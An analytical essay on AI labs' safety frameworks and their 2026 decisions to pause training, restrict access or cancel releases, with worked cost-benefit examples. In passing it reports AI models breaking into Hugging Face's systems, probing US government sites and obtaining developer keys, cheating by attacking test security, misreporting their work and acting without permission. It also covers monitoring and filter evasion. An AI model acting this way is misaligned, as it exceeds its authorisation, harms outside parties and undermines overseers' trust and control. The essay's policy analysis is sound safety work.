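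In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. If a safety requirement applies only above a certain level of ability, a lab that doesn't realise a model has reached that level won't apply it. Monitoring during training and testing should therefore start well below the level at which the lab expects trouble.

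*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes a related objection to rules that block only dangerous releases. A driver heading towards a cliff shouldn't plan to brake just before the edge, because the brakes may work more slowly than expected. Thieves may also steal a lab's research methods before the lab has built a dangerous model. These are good reasons to start some safeguards early, but they don't show that every expensive step should start early.

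In the first version of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind planned to put further deployment or development on hold, or take other measures such as running more precise tests, if a model reached an alert threshold before safeguards were ready. Under version 3.1, the company instead analyses the risk and draws up a "response plan", which will usually involve adding safeguards. The 2024 wording already offered an alternative to a pause, which makes the change smaller, but readers could at least see that a pause was one of the expected responses.

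OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) is more explicit. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which version 2 of the framework doesn't describe. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework generally doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The omission matters because OpenAI can end a halt by deciding that its safeguards are good enough.

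Other developers have made similar promises to stop. METR compared twelve companies' policies and lists, as a common element, a commitment to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the company can put safeguards in place. Meta's 2025 framework, for example, called for release with appropriate safeguards at "moderate" risk, no release at "high" risk, and a stop to development at "critical" risk. METR cautions that each policy takes its own approach. A promise to halt once a capability has emerged also does not cover what a company will do while it is still unsure whether one has.

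Anthropic has moved away from fixed triggers. The first two versions of its safety policy used AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards the company had to adopt when a model crossed a capability threshold. The third level included filters on questions and answers about weapons, and stronger protection of the model's weights. Version 3, from February 2026, instead requires Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards together, and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy still has capability thresholds and lists the safeguards Anthropic plans at each one. Version 3.4, from July 2026, was still current on December 2, according to Anthropic.

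A Risk Report can consider factors that a fixed trigger ignores, such as the downsides of a delay and whether the lab could reverse a release. But outsiders can't tell in advance which result would stop a model. A later clarification states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. In November 2026, the company used that freedom to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

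### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. It can conclude that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI's top management can accept or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Employees may ask for a summary of the results and recommendations, with some limits for sensitive information.

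Google DeepMind gives much less detail. Under its framework, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify that function. Anthropic plans to have outside experts review its Risk Reports. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, has been able to request such a review, and the choice of reviewers requires the Trust's approval.

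Every framework leaves much to judgement, so it matters whether decision-makers take the whole harm into account. Suppose the managers in the one-period example count only a quarter of it, because outsiders would bear the rest. They then value full release at 10 − 20p and restricted access at 4 − 2p. They will restrict access only once the chance of danger exceeds 33%, instead of the 8% that applies when they count all the harm, and will never hold the model back, however dangerous it looks. Independent reviewers can help correct this, but only if they see the evidence before the release and managers have to respond to their findings.

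### When the evidence stays unclear

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can respond to an unclear result by ordering a deep dive. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, the company also starts work on safeguards before reaching a formal conclusion. This is useful because the safeguards will be ready sooner if the model is found to cross the threshold. But the main text of the framework sets no deadline for the deep dive and doesn't specify what the company may do with the model in the meantime.

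OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to setting a default. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also explains that on some tests, a low score shows that a model lacks a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it.

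"Cannot rule out" covers a wide range of probabilities, so it is a sensible trigger for steps that sacrifice little but a poor one for steps that sacrifice a lot. A lab might be unable to rule out a danger whether it considers that danger 2% or 40% likely. In the one-period example, full release is worth −22 at 40% but 8.4 at 2%, where holding the model back would waste almost all of the benefit. A lab that can't rule out a danger should therefore tighten its security and run more tests immediately, but it should at least roughly estimate the probability before deciding how long to hold a model back.

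OpenAI's framework required a halt only for models that had reached the Critical level, but OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out that level for Astra. It paused just the work that did not meet its new security rules. A complete halt would also have stopped the tests that could show whether Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

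In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it announced on September 1 that Astra had reached that level, it still assessed the model's safeguards under the existing framework and found them sufficient. OpenAI described the safeguards and some of the tests in detail, but outsiders could not check whether Astra met a Critical standard because the company had not published one beforehand.

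OpenAI had by then promised to change the framework. Its August 18 announcement used the word "evolve", while Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin described a rewrite. By early December the company had apparently not published a new version, though it had described several parts of its new approach. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company wrote that it was working on a framework to make this a formal practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out different protections for research, internal use and external release.

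This would change when a lab has to act. Under version 2, a lab tests a model and then adds safeguards if the result is bad enough. Under the September guidelines, it would need evidence of safety before continuing, so an unclear result would count against going ahead. Westover doubts that such rules will work in practice, because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing argument that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on loose judgements under pressure to let development continue. The objection is strongest for models near the Critical level, where labs can no longer argue that a model is too weak to do harm.

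OpenAI's clearest published rule for an unclear signal applies to much smaller decisions. OpenAI now monitors models while they train or run tests with software tools. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

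The rule sets a deadline for the teams and specifies what to do if they are still unsure when it passes. It suits this case because a short pause in one activity does little harm, while a break-in can do permanent damage. The monitoring is a greater burden, using roughly 20% of the computing power used by the work it covers. A company could not apply the same rule to a major release, because half an hour is far too short to determine whether a model is dangerous. It could still set a longer deadline and state what it would do if the tests remained unclear.

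Anthropic took a low-effort step of this kind in February 2026, just before it replaced its old policy. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain how it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The report took some staff time but did not delay anyone's access to the model, so it was worth writing even if the threshold was probably still some way off.

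Google DeepMind defines one of its Tracked levels partly by its own uncertainty. A model reaches that level if it is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The company then regularly assesses the risk, including from its own internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. This level triggers a fairly light response early, and the more demanding requirements begin at the Critical levels.

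### Severity or reversibility

The three companies grade their responses mainly by the severity of the harm. OpenAI's requirements increase from High to Critical, and Google DeepMind's increase from Tracked to Critical. Severity is a reasonable starting point, because a step that prevents more harm is worth taking earlier. But a lab that looks only at severity ignores the downsides of its response and whether it can undo that response.

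Reversibility helps determine which risks OpenAI tracks, but not how it responds to them. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people either feel it at once or have no feasible way to repair it. OpenAI notes that Meta's framework partly inspired these criteria. OpenAI considers AI self-improvement potentially irremediable. Political persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, so the company handles it under other policies.

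Google DeepMind considers how well society could recover when it recommends how strongly to protect a model's weights. It argues for strong protection in biology because defences against some biological weapons are hard to build. For cyberattacks, it argues that automated defences and other adaptations make even stronger security not worthwhile. It makes a similar argument about manipulation, where harm develops more slowly. Despite these differences, it recommends the same level of security for all three.

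Anthropic considers reversibility when it assesses sabotage by its own models. One of its thresholds covers systems that could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic says irreversible sabotage would generally go unnoticed, presumably because staff can repair damage they know about. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) therefore considers reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, and concludes that Anthropic's safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from either. The distinction helps in choosing safeguards, because a monitor that checks a model's work a few hours later may be enough if staff can still undo the damage, but an irreversible action has to be blocked before it happens.

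These examples concern whether people can undo the harm. The frameworks give less guidance on whether a lab can undo its own response, although some of their rules favour reversible steps. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if it judges the remaining risk acceptable even for a model that has reached a threshold. OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive steps that still reduce the risk.

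Publishing weights is the least reversible step, so it should require the strongest evidence of safety. Suppose publishing would raise the benefit in the one-period example from 10 to 12 but double the harm to 160, because the lab could no longer cut off an attacker. The lab should then publish only if the chance of danger is below 2.5%, though it could release the model on its own service at any chance up to 8%.

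OpenAI's testing partly reflects this difference. Publishing a model's weights can require new reports on its capabilities and safeguards, and testers should consider what attackers could achieve by retraining the model, as OpenAI's testers did with gpt-oss. But the safeguards have to meet the same standard as for any other release, which is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Google DeepMind can accept weaker security than it normally recommends if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. It does not require a larger margin of benefit over risk to compensate for being unable to withdraw the model.

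## When is a pause the right response?

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work on new models more than once. Some pauses stopped training, while others limited internal use or postponed a release. A pause helps only if it stops the activity that could cause the harm, so a lab should first work out which activity that is.

### What each kind of pause prevents

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, which gives it much of its general ability. If a lab delays pretraining, the more capable model doesn't exist yet, so nobody can steal it. Reinforcement learning comes later and often lets the model run code or use other tools. The model can therefore break into an outside system during training, and pausing this stage prevents that.

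| Pause in | Harm it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Theft or misuse of a more capable model | Every later stage of the next model starts late |
| Reinforcement learning | Break-ins during training; new dangerous skills | The next version arrives late; chips stand idle unless the lab finds other work for them |
| Internal use | Unauthorised actions by the model on the lab's systems or through them | Slower research, including safety research |
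| Release | Misuse by outsiders; unauthorised actions while working for customers | Users miss the benefits and the lab loses income |

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so postponing a release would not have prevented the break-in. But a lab that fears novices will use its finished model to make weapons can prevent most of that harm by holding back the release. Pausing training as well would mainly protect people from the lab's next model.

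### Astra from August 7 to September 1

OpenAI was already slowing down before it announced Astra's test results. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy, including some of Astra's training. In the first week of August, an OpenAI engineer told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

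On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, and it announced this the next day. It paused the less secure work on Astra, began monitoring the model whenever it used tools, and told the White House that it planned to delay the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak saying he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

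On August 18 OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Meanwhile, the company used smaller training runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. Besides the 20% computing overhead of monitoring, OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, but gave no figures for these.

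The large run restarted on August 28 under the new requirements, but OpenAI still held back some smaller experiments. On September 1 the company concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It planned to release the model soon but limit the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

OpenAI learned a lot about Astra in the 25 days after its first announcement. While working on the 20 recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. But OpenAI described attacks on only one browser and one operating system, so concluding that Astra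 could attack "many" such systems still required judgement.

The company also learned about Astra's behaviour and safeguards. It gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI relied on filters and monitoring to catch the roughly one in twelve that Astra did not refuse.

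Postponing the release gave OpenAI time for this work. OpenAI learned less about Astra's abilities from the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, because that pause was meant to secure the training systems after the break-in.

If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have delayed a safe model by up to 25 days, possibly less, because it had not announced a release date and the model may not have been ready. The two-week pause should not count against the alarm, because the break-in had prompted it. The new security would still have been useful, since weaker models had already escaped from their test environments and OpenAI needed better isolation and monitoring whatever Astra could do.

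The running example gives a rough idea of when such a delay is worthwhile. If each period lasts ten weeks, a week's delay loses a benefit of 1, and a 25-day delay loses about 3.6 of the 20 that a safe model would bring. If the lab knows whether the model is dangerous by the end of the delay, waiting is worth 0.8 × 16.4 = 13.1, compared with 4 for releasing immediately. Waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above about 6%. OpenAI did not publish a probability, but a lab whose model has just done well enough to raise the possibility of Critical capabilities would probably put the chance higher.

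### Pausing over behaviour

On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it paused training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In one incident, agents found developer keys for a Department of Education data service. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, which evaluates AI, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

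The known incidents did little damage, and the agents do not appear to have disclosed any nonpublic information. But a more capable model that ignored its instructions in the same way could do much more damage, which is a reason to investigate before training one.

Three days later, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra that it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse at being honest about what it had and hadn't done, and at staying within its permissions. It was not always truthful about its work, carried on with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when doing so might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest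 model over security concerns*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance the model's greater persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI abandoned the release, although Beaumont's headline calls this a delay. Ray (2026) also reported the cancellation in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company said it would work on the safety of later models instead.

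The warning about Astra had concerned what the model could do if someone used it for an attack, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was mainly how it behaved, even with an honest user, so checking users' identities would do little to solve it. More tests might have measured the problem more precisely, but OpenAI already knew enough to judge the model too unreliable to release. It had to decide whether to repair this model or move on to a better one. Moving on was probably a smaller loss than it sounds, because customers could keep using earlier models and OpenAI expected later ones to be more capable.

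Outside experts largely welcomed the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, compared OpenAI to a carmaker that should not sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield was more sceptical of slowing down and argued that governments should set enforceable rules.

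### Anthropic's delays

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the summer, after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

The delays that Anthropic announced on November 30 were different because its chief executive presented the main one as a precaution. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the delays alongside proposals for a federal law. The company's four measures had different purposes, though press accounts often treated them as one.

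| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | The filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | Until the filters improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | No stated length |
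| Use of new frontier models in research to improve later ones | To try out a limit on how fast AI improves AI | 14 days after training, perhaps longer in future |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei describing the held releases and the limited internal use separately, but applies the six weeks to the public release. Pretraining of the next model will begin in January at the earliest, so the finished model will come later. Readers could also take the headline of Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, to mean a January launch.

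The pretraining delay has the clearest connection to reversibility, because Anthropic could not recover stolen weights. Holding back releases protects the public from misuse of models Anthropic has already trained, so doing one would not remove the need for the other.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose almost half its lead in six weeks. Anthropic also assigned people to the work it wanted to finish. According to Constantin, it had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

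### What makes a pause productive

A pause should begin with a question whose answer could change what the lab does next. For Astra, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had Critical capabilities and whether its safeguards were strong enough. Someone must also be working on the answer. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies "must make wise use of the time we gain". A lab that stops training but leaves its safety staff without access to the model may gain very little.

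Work done during a pause can also make it worthwhile by reducing the danger, even if it reveals nothing new. Suppose the lab in the running example spends the first period building safeguards that cut the harm from a dangerous model from 80 to 8. Releasing the model in the second period is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 8.4, compared with 4 for releasing it unprotected at the start. The lab no longer needs to know whether the model is dangerous, because with the safeguards even a dangerous one would bring a net benefit of 2. Anthropic's wait for better filters makes sense for this reason, and could be worthwhile even if nobody ever settled exactly what the models can do.

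A lab also needs a review date, because work on hard safety questions can continue indefinitely. At each review, it should ask how likely more time is to help. Suppose a week's delay again loses a benefit of 1, 20 weeks of benefit remain, and the lab has no answer yet. Releasing now is worth 4. If a decisive result arrives next week, the lab's position will be worth 0.8 × 19 = 15.2, and if it doesn't, releasing then will be worth 3. Waiting another week is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a decisive result in that week is above about 8%. If the result needs a month of work, the lab should weigh the benefit lost over the whole month against the chance of an answer by the end.

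Anthropic will extend its pretraining delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. But it has not published what would satisfy it, so outsiders will find it hard to judge the decision. OpenAI's condition for ending its September pause was also vague. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a statement that doesn't specify the safeguards or how well they must work.

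Conditions for resuming are more useful if the lab writes them down before it sees the results. They should cover what the lab must build, which tests the model must pass, and who decides whether to resume. The tests should include some that the training team has not seen. As Barez warns, training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not remove the underlying cause.

Passing such tests still leaves some risk. If a model never oversteps its instructions in 1,000 fresh tests, the lab can be 95% confident that the true violation rate in similar situations is below about 0.3%. At a million tasks a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 violations daily. For a model that acts on its own, the conditions should therefore also require monitoring that can detect and stop a violation before it does lasting damage.

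### Are pauses just publicity?

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. A company can benefit from looking careful. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when they announced their summer pauses, and Nolan wrote that they seemed to be competing to show which was more attuned to safety.

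Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Although a single day's rise can have many causes, this one suggests that investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, which makes the delay weaker evidence of a sacrifice.

Publicity is also part of Amodei's plan. He wants Anthropic to show by example that "responsible practices are possible", so that job applicants and customers put pressure on other companies to copy them. A company can therefore publicize a pause and still be sincere. A better test of its sincerity is whether it gave up something it would otherwise have had.

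By that test, GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest case. OpenAI gave up the release of a model that was more capable than its predecessors and only days or weeks from launch. The pretraining delay is harder to assess. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time on their later training anyway. If so, Anthropic gave up little by delaying. The company's earlier schedule and its records of computing use could show whether this was the case. Anthropic has given METR and other outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees, so they may be able to check.

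### Do pauses become permanent?

The pauses of summer 2026 were short. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and restarted its largest run three weeks after the warning about Astra, while Anthropic paused training for several weeks. These are only a few cases, all from companies with strong reasons to resume, and they provide little evidence about a pause that a government might impose.

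A pause can still become permanent without anyone intending it. In the running example, releasing the model at the start is worth 4, but releasing it after a period in which the lab learns nothing and builds nothing is worth −6, because less of the model's useful life remains and the possible harm is as large as before. A lab that would have released the model at the start should now never release it. This is most likely for a model that a better one will soon replace, but losing such a model also matters less.

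Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not weeks. A short pause can give a lab time to secure a training system or test one model, but it is unlikely to solve alignment.

Short pauses may also have to be frequent. OpenAI stopped training again four weeks after it restarted its largest run. The incidents that prompted the second pause dated from the summer, so they don't show that the safeguards OpenAI added in August had failed. But the company expects to "hit pause" again as other problems emerge. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and that the companies still seem to lack serious preventative controls. A lab that expects to pause repeatedly could at least publish standing conditions for stopping and resuming,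 so it doesn't have to invent them during each incident.

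## When does restricted access do better than a pause or a full release?

A lab that delays a release gives up the whole benefit while it waits. Restricted access keeps part of that benefit, and the lab can still release the model fully or withdraw it once it has better evidence. Whether this is better than waiting depends mainly on how much of the harm the restriction prevents.

### Ways to restrict a model

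A lab can limit who uses a model, what they can do with it, or how much they can do.

| Form of restriction | How it works | How attackers may get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | The lab invites organisations it trusts | Using a partner's account or a careless contractor |
| Verified users | Anyone can apply, and the lab checks their identity and purpose | Stealing or faking an identity |
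| Blocked functions | The model refuses certain tasks, or filters stop them | Disguising a task or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces |
| Usage limits | The lab caps how much each account can do | Opening many accounts |
| Release to all with stronger safeguards | Everyone gets the model, with extra filters and monitoring | The same tricks, with many more people trying them |

Usage limits help because many attacks need repeated attempts. If an attacker succeeds one time in ten, a cap of five attempts leaves only a 41% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a limit of this kind, under which only trusted users can run large-scale automated searches for software flaws.

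Labs often combine these forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 is for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### Restricted access in the running example

If the lab in the running example restricts access in the first period, the benefit falls from 10 to 4, and the harm from a dangerous model falls from 80 to 8. With a 0.2 probability that the model is dangerous, the first period is worth 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4.

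Meanwhile, the lab runs its test, and in the second period it releases the model fully if the model passes. If restricted use does not change the value of a later full release, the lab gets this 2.4 in addition to the value of waiting for the test. The table uses the good test (5% misses, 10% false alarms) and the slow, poor test (20% misses, 30% false alarms) from the earlier calculation.

| Choice in the first period | With the good test | With the poor test |
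|---|---|---|
| Full release | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 6.5 | 2.8 |
| Restrict access | 8.9 | 5.2 |

With the poor test, a lab that can only wait or release should release at once. A lab that can also restrict access should do so while it runs the test, because the income from selected users pays for the delay.

These results depend on how well the restriction works. If a quarter of the harm gets through, the first period is worth 4 − 0.2 × 20 = 0, and restricted access is no better than waiting. With the poor test, the next-best choice is a full release worth 4, so restricted access is the best choice only if less than 17.5% of the harm gets through.

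The best choice also depends on how likely the model is to be dangerous. With the good test and a restriction that lets through a tenth of the harm, restricted access is best when that chance is between about 12% and 50%. Below that range, the lab should release the model fully, and above it, withhold the model until the test is finished.

Restricted use can also improve the test. Suppose selected users find weaknesses in the poor test that let the lab cut misses to 10% and false alarms to 20%. The test is then worth 5 instead of 2.8, which raises the total for restricted access to 7.4. The lab could then accept a restriction that let through up to 31% of the harm.

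### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic and OpenAI each faced an unclear result about biological weapons in 2025, and both released the model to everyone with stronger safeguards.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed the safeguards of ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. It had ruled out that need for its previous model but warned that the next ones might be different. Its policy required the ASL-3 safeguards unless it could show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing the safeguards before any of its models needed them.

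Anthropic designed the filters narrowly, to stop long sequences of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons rather than single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. The company also introduced more than 100 security controls. One of them limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights, which are very large.

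Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. Nine months later, it still could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold in biology, so the safeguards had become a lasting requirement. Its plan for meeting the standard did let some users work without the filters, though.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and run commands on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High. The model refused requests that might help someone make a weapon, and other systems flagged suspicious requests for experts to review. Fortune (2025) quoted a post on X in which OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote that releasing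 the model without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

Test scores alone do not explain this decision. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the model performed similarly to earlier ones such as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, so OpenAI seems to have become more cautious about roughly the same evidence. In August it gave the same explanation for treating GPT-5 as High. The laboratory trial that summer did not settle whether such models help novices.

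A broad release makes sense here because few people need help with dangerous biology, so a filter can stop much of the harm while affecting most users little. Suppose a filter reduces the lab's benefit in the running example by 1 in each period. Releasing the filtered model to everyone would be worth more than restricted access followed by the good test if the filter stopped more than 43% of the harm.

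But a biological attack could do much more damage than the example assumes. If the harm were 800 instead of 80, the filter would have to stop about 89% of it before the release was worth anything. Test results for real filters are hard to compare with that figure. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones. OpenAI expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so a filter that misses 17% of single requests may stop more than 83% of whole attacks. It may stop fewer if attackers learn which requests get through.

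### Mythos Preview and the defenders

Filters work less well in cybersecurity, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. A security team that finds a flaw often writes a small working attack, called a proof of concept, to check that the flaw is real and judge how urgently to fix it. A filter can't easily tell this team's requests from an attacker's, so the lab has to know who is asking.

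In April 2026, Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic (including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

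Anthropic had much clearer evidence about Mythos Preview than about Claude Opus 4, because Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws. It was unclear whether defenders could repair them before attackers had a similar tool. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* asked whether the partners could "fix the internet before others catch up".

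A few partners can deliver much of the benefit in a case like this. When Google fixes a flaw in its browser, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people without access to the model. In the running example, restricted access brings an assumed 40% of the full benefit, and the share could be higher for widely used software. It would be much lower for a model used mainly for tutoring, since a tutor helps only the people who can use it.

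By June about 150 organisations had received the preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The partners had a head start of about two months on Fable 5's public release, which is little time for an organisation that has to test each repair before installing it.

### The terms of Astra's release

When OpenAI delayed Astra, it was already running Daybreak, a programme for verified defenders. On August 10, three days after announcing the warning about Astra, it expanded the programme and released GPT-5.6-Cyber, an older model that it had retrained to refuse fewer security requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* argues that these moves were consistent with the delay, though they look like a reversal. OpenAI offered the model only to vetted users and had judged it to be below the Critical level.

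OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) sets out two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives defenders the general models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. Applicants must prove their identity, accept monitoring and make legal declarations about how they will use the models.

OpenAI then released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it within days. Ordinary users could ask for defensive work such as checking code for flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from using it to write attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The table shows the share of test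 requests that Astra completed for each group.

| Type of request | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof of concept for a flaw | 2.4% | 92% |
| Practice attacks on systems, with permission | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Even for Daybreak Blue users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of them. OpenAI therefore gave its strongest model tighter limits than a weaker one, even for users it had vetted.

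OpenAI also restricts individual accounts. If an account looks risky, Astra refuses a wider range of security requests, and OpenAI can suspend or ban the user. Whenever Astra works with tools, a separate system monitors it for unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says this monitoring takes significant computing power. The system can stop a task, but because it runs alongside the work, Astra may do some harm before the system intervenes.

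These figures measure how well OpenAI can separate the two groups of users, but not how much harm the separation prevents. That also depends on whether attackers can get into Daybreak and how much an ordinary user can achieve through disguised requests. Before the launch, OpenAI's own testers found new ways to make Astra help with attacks, and the company added further protections against them. Four outside firms found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

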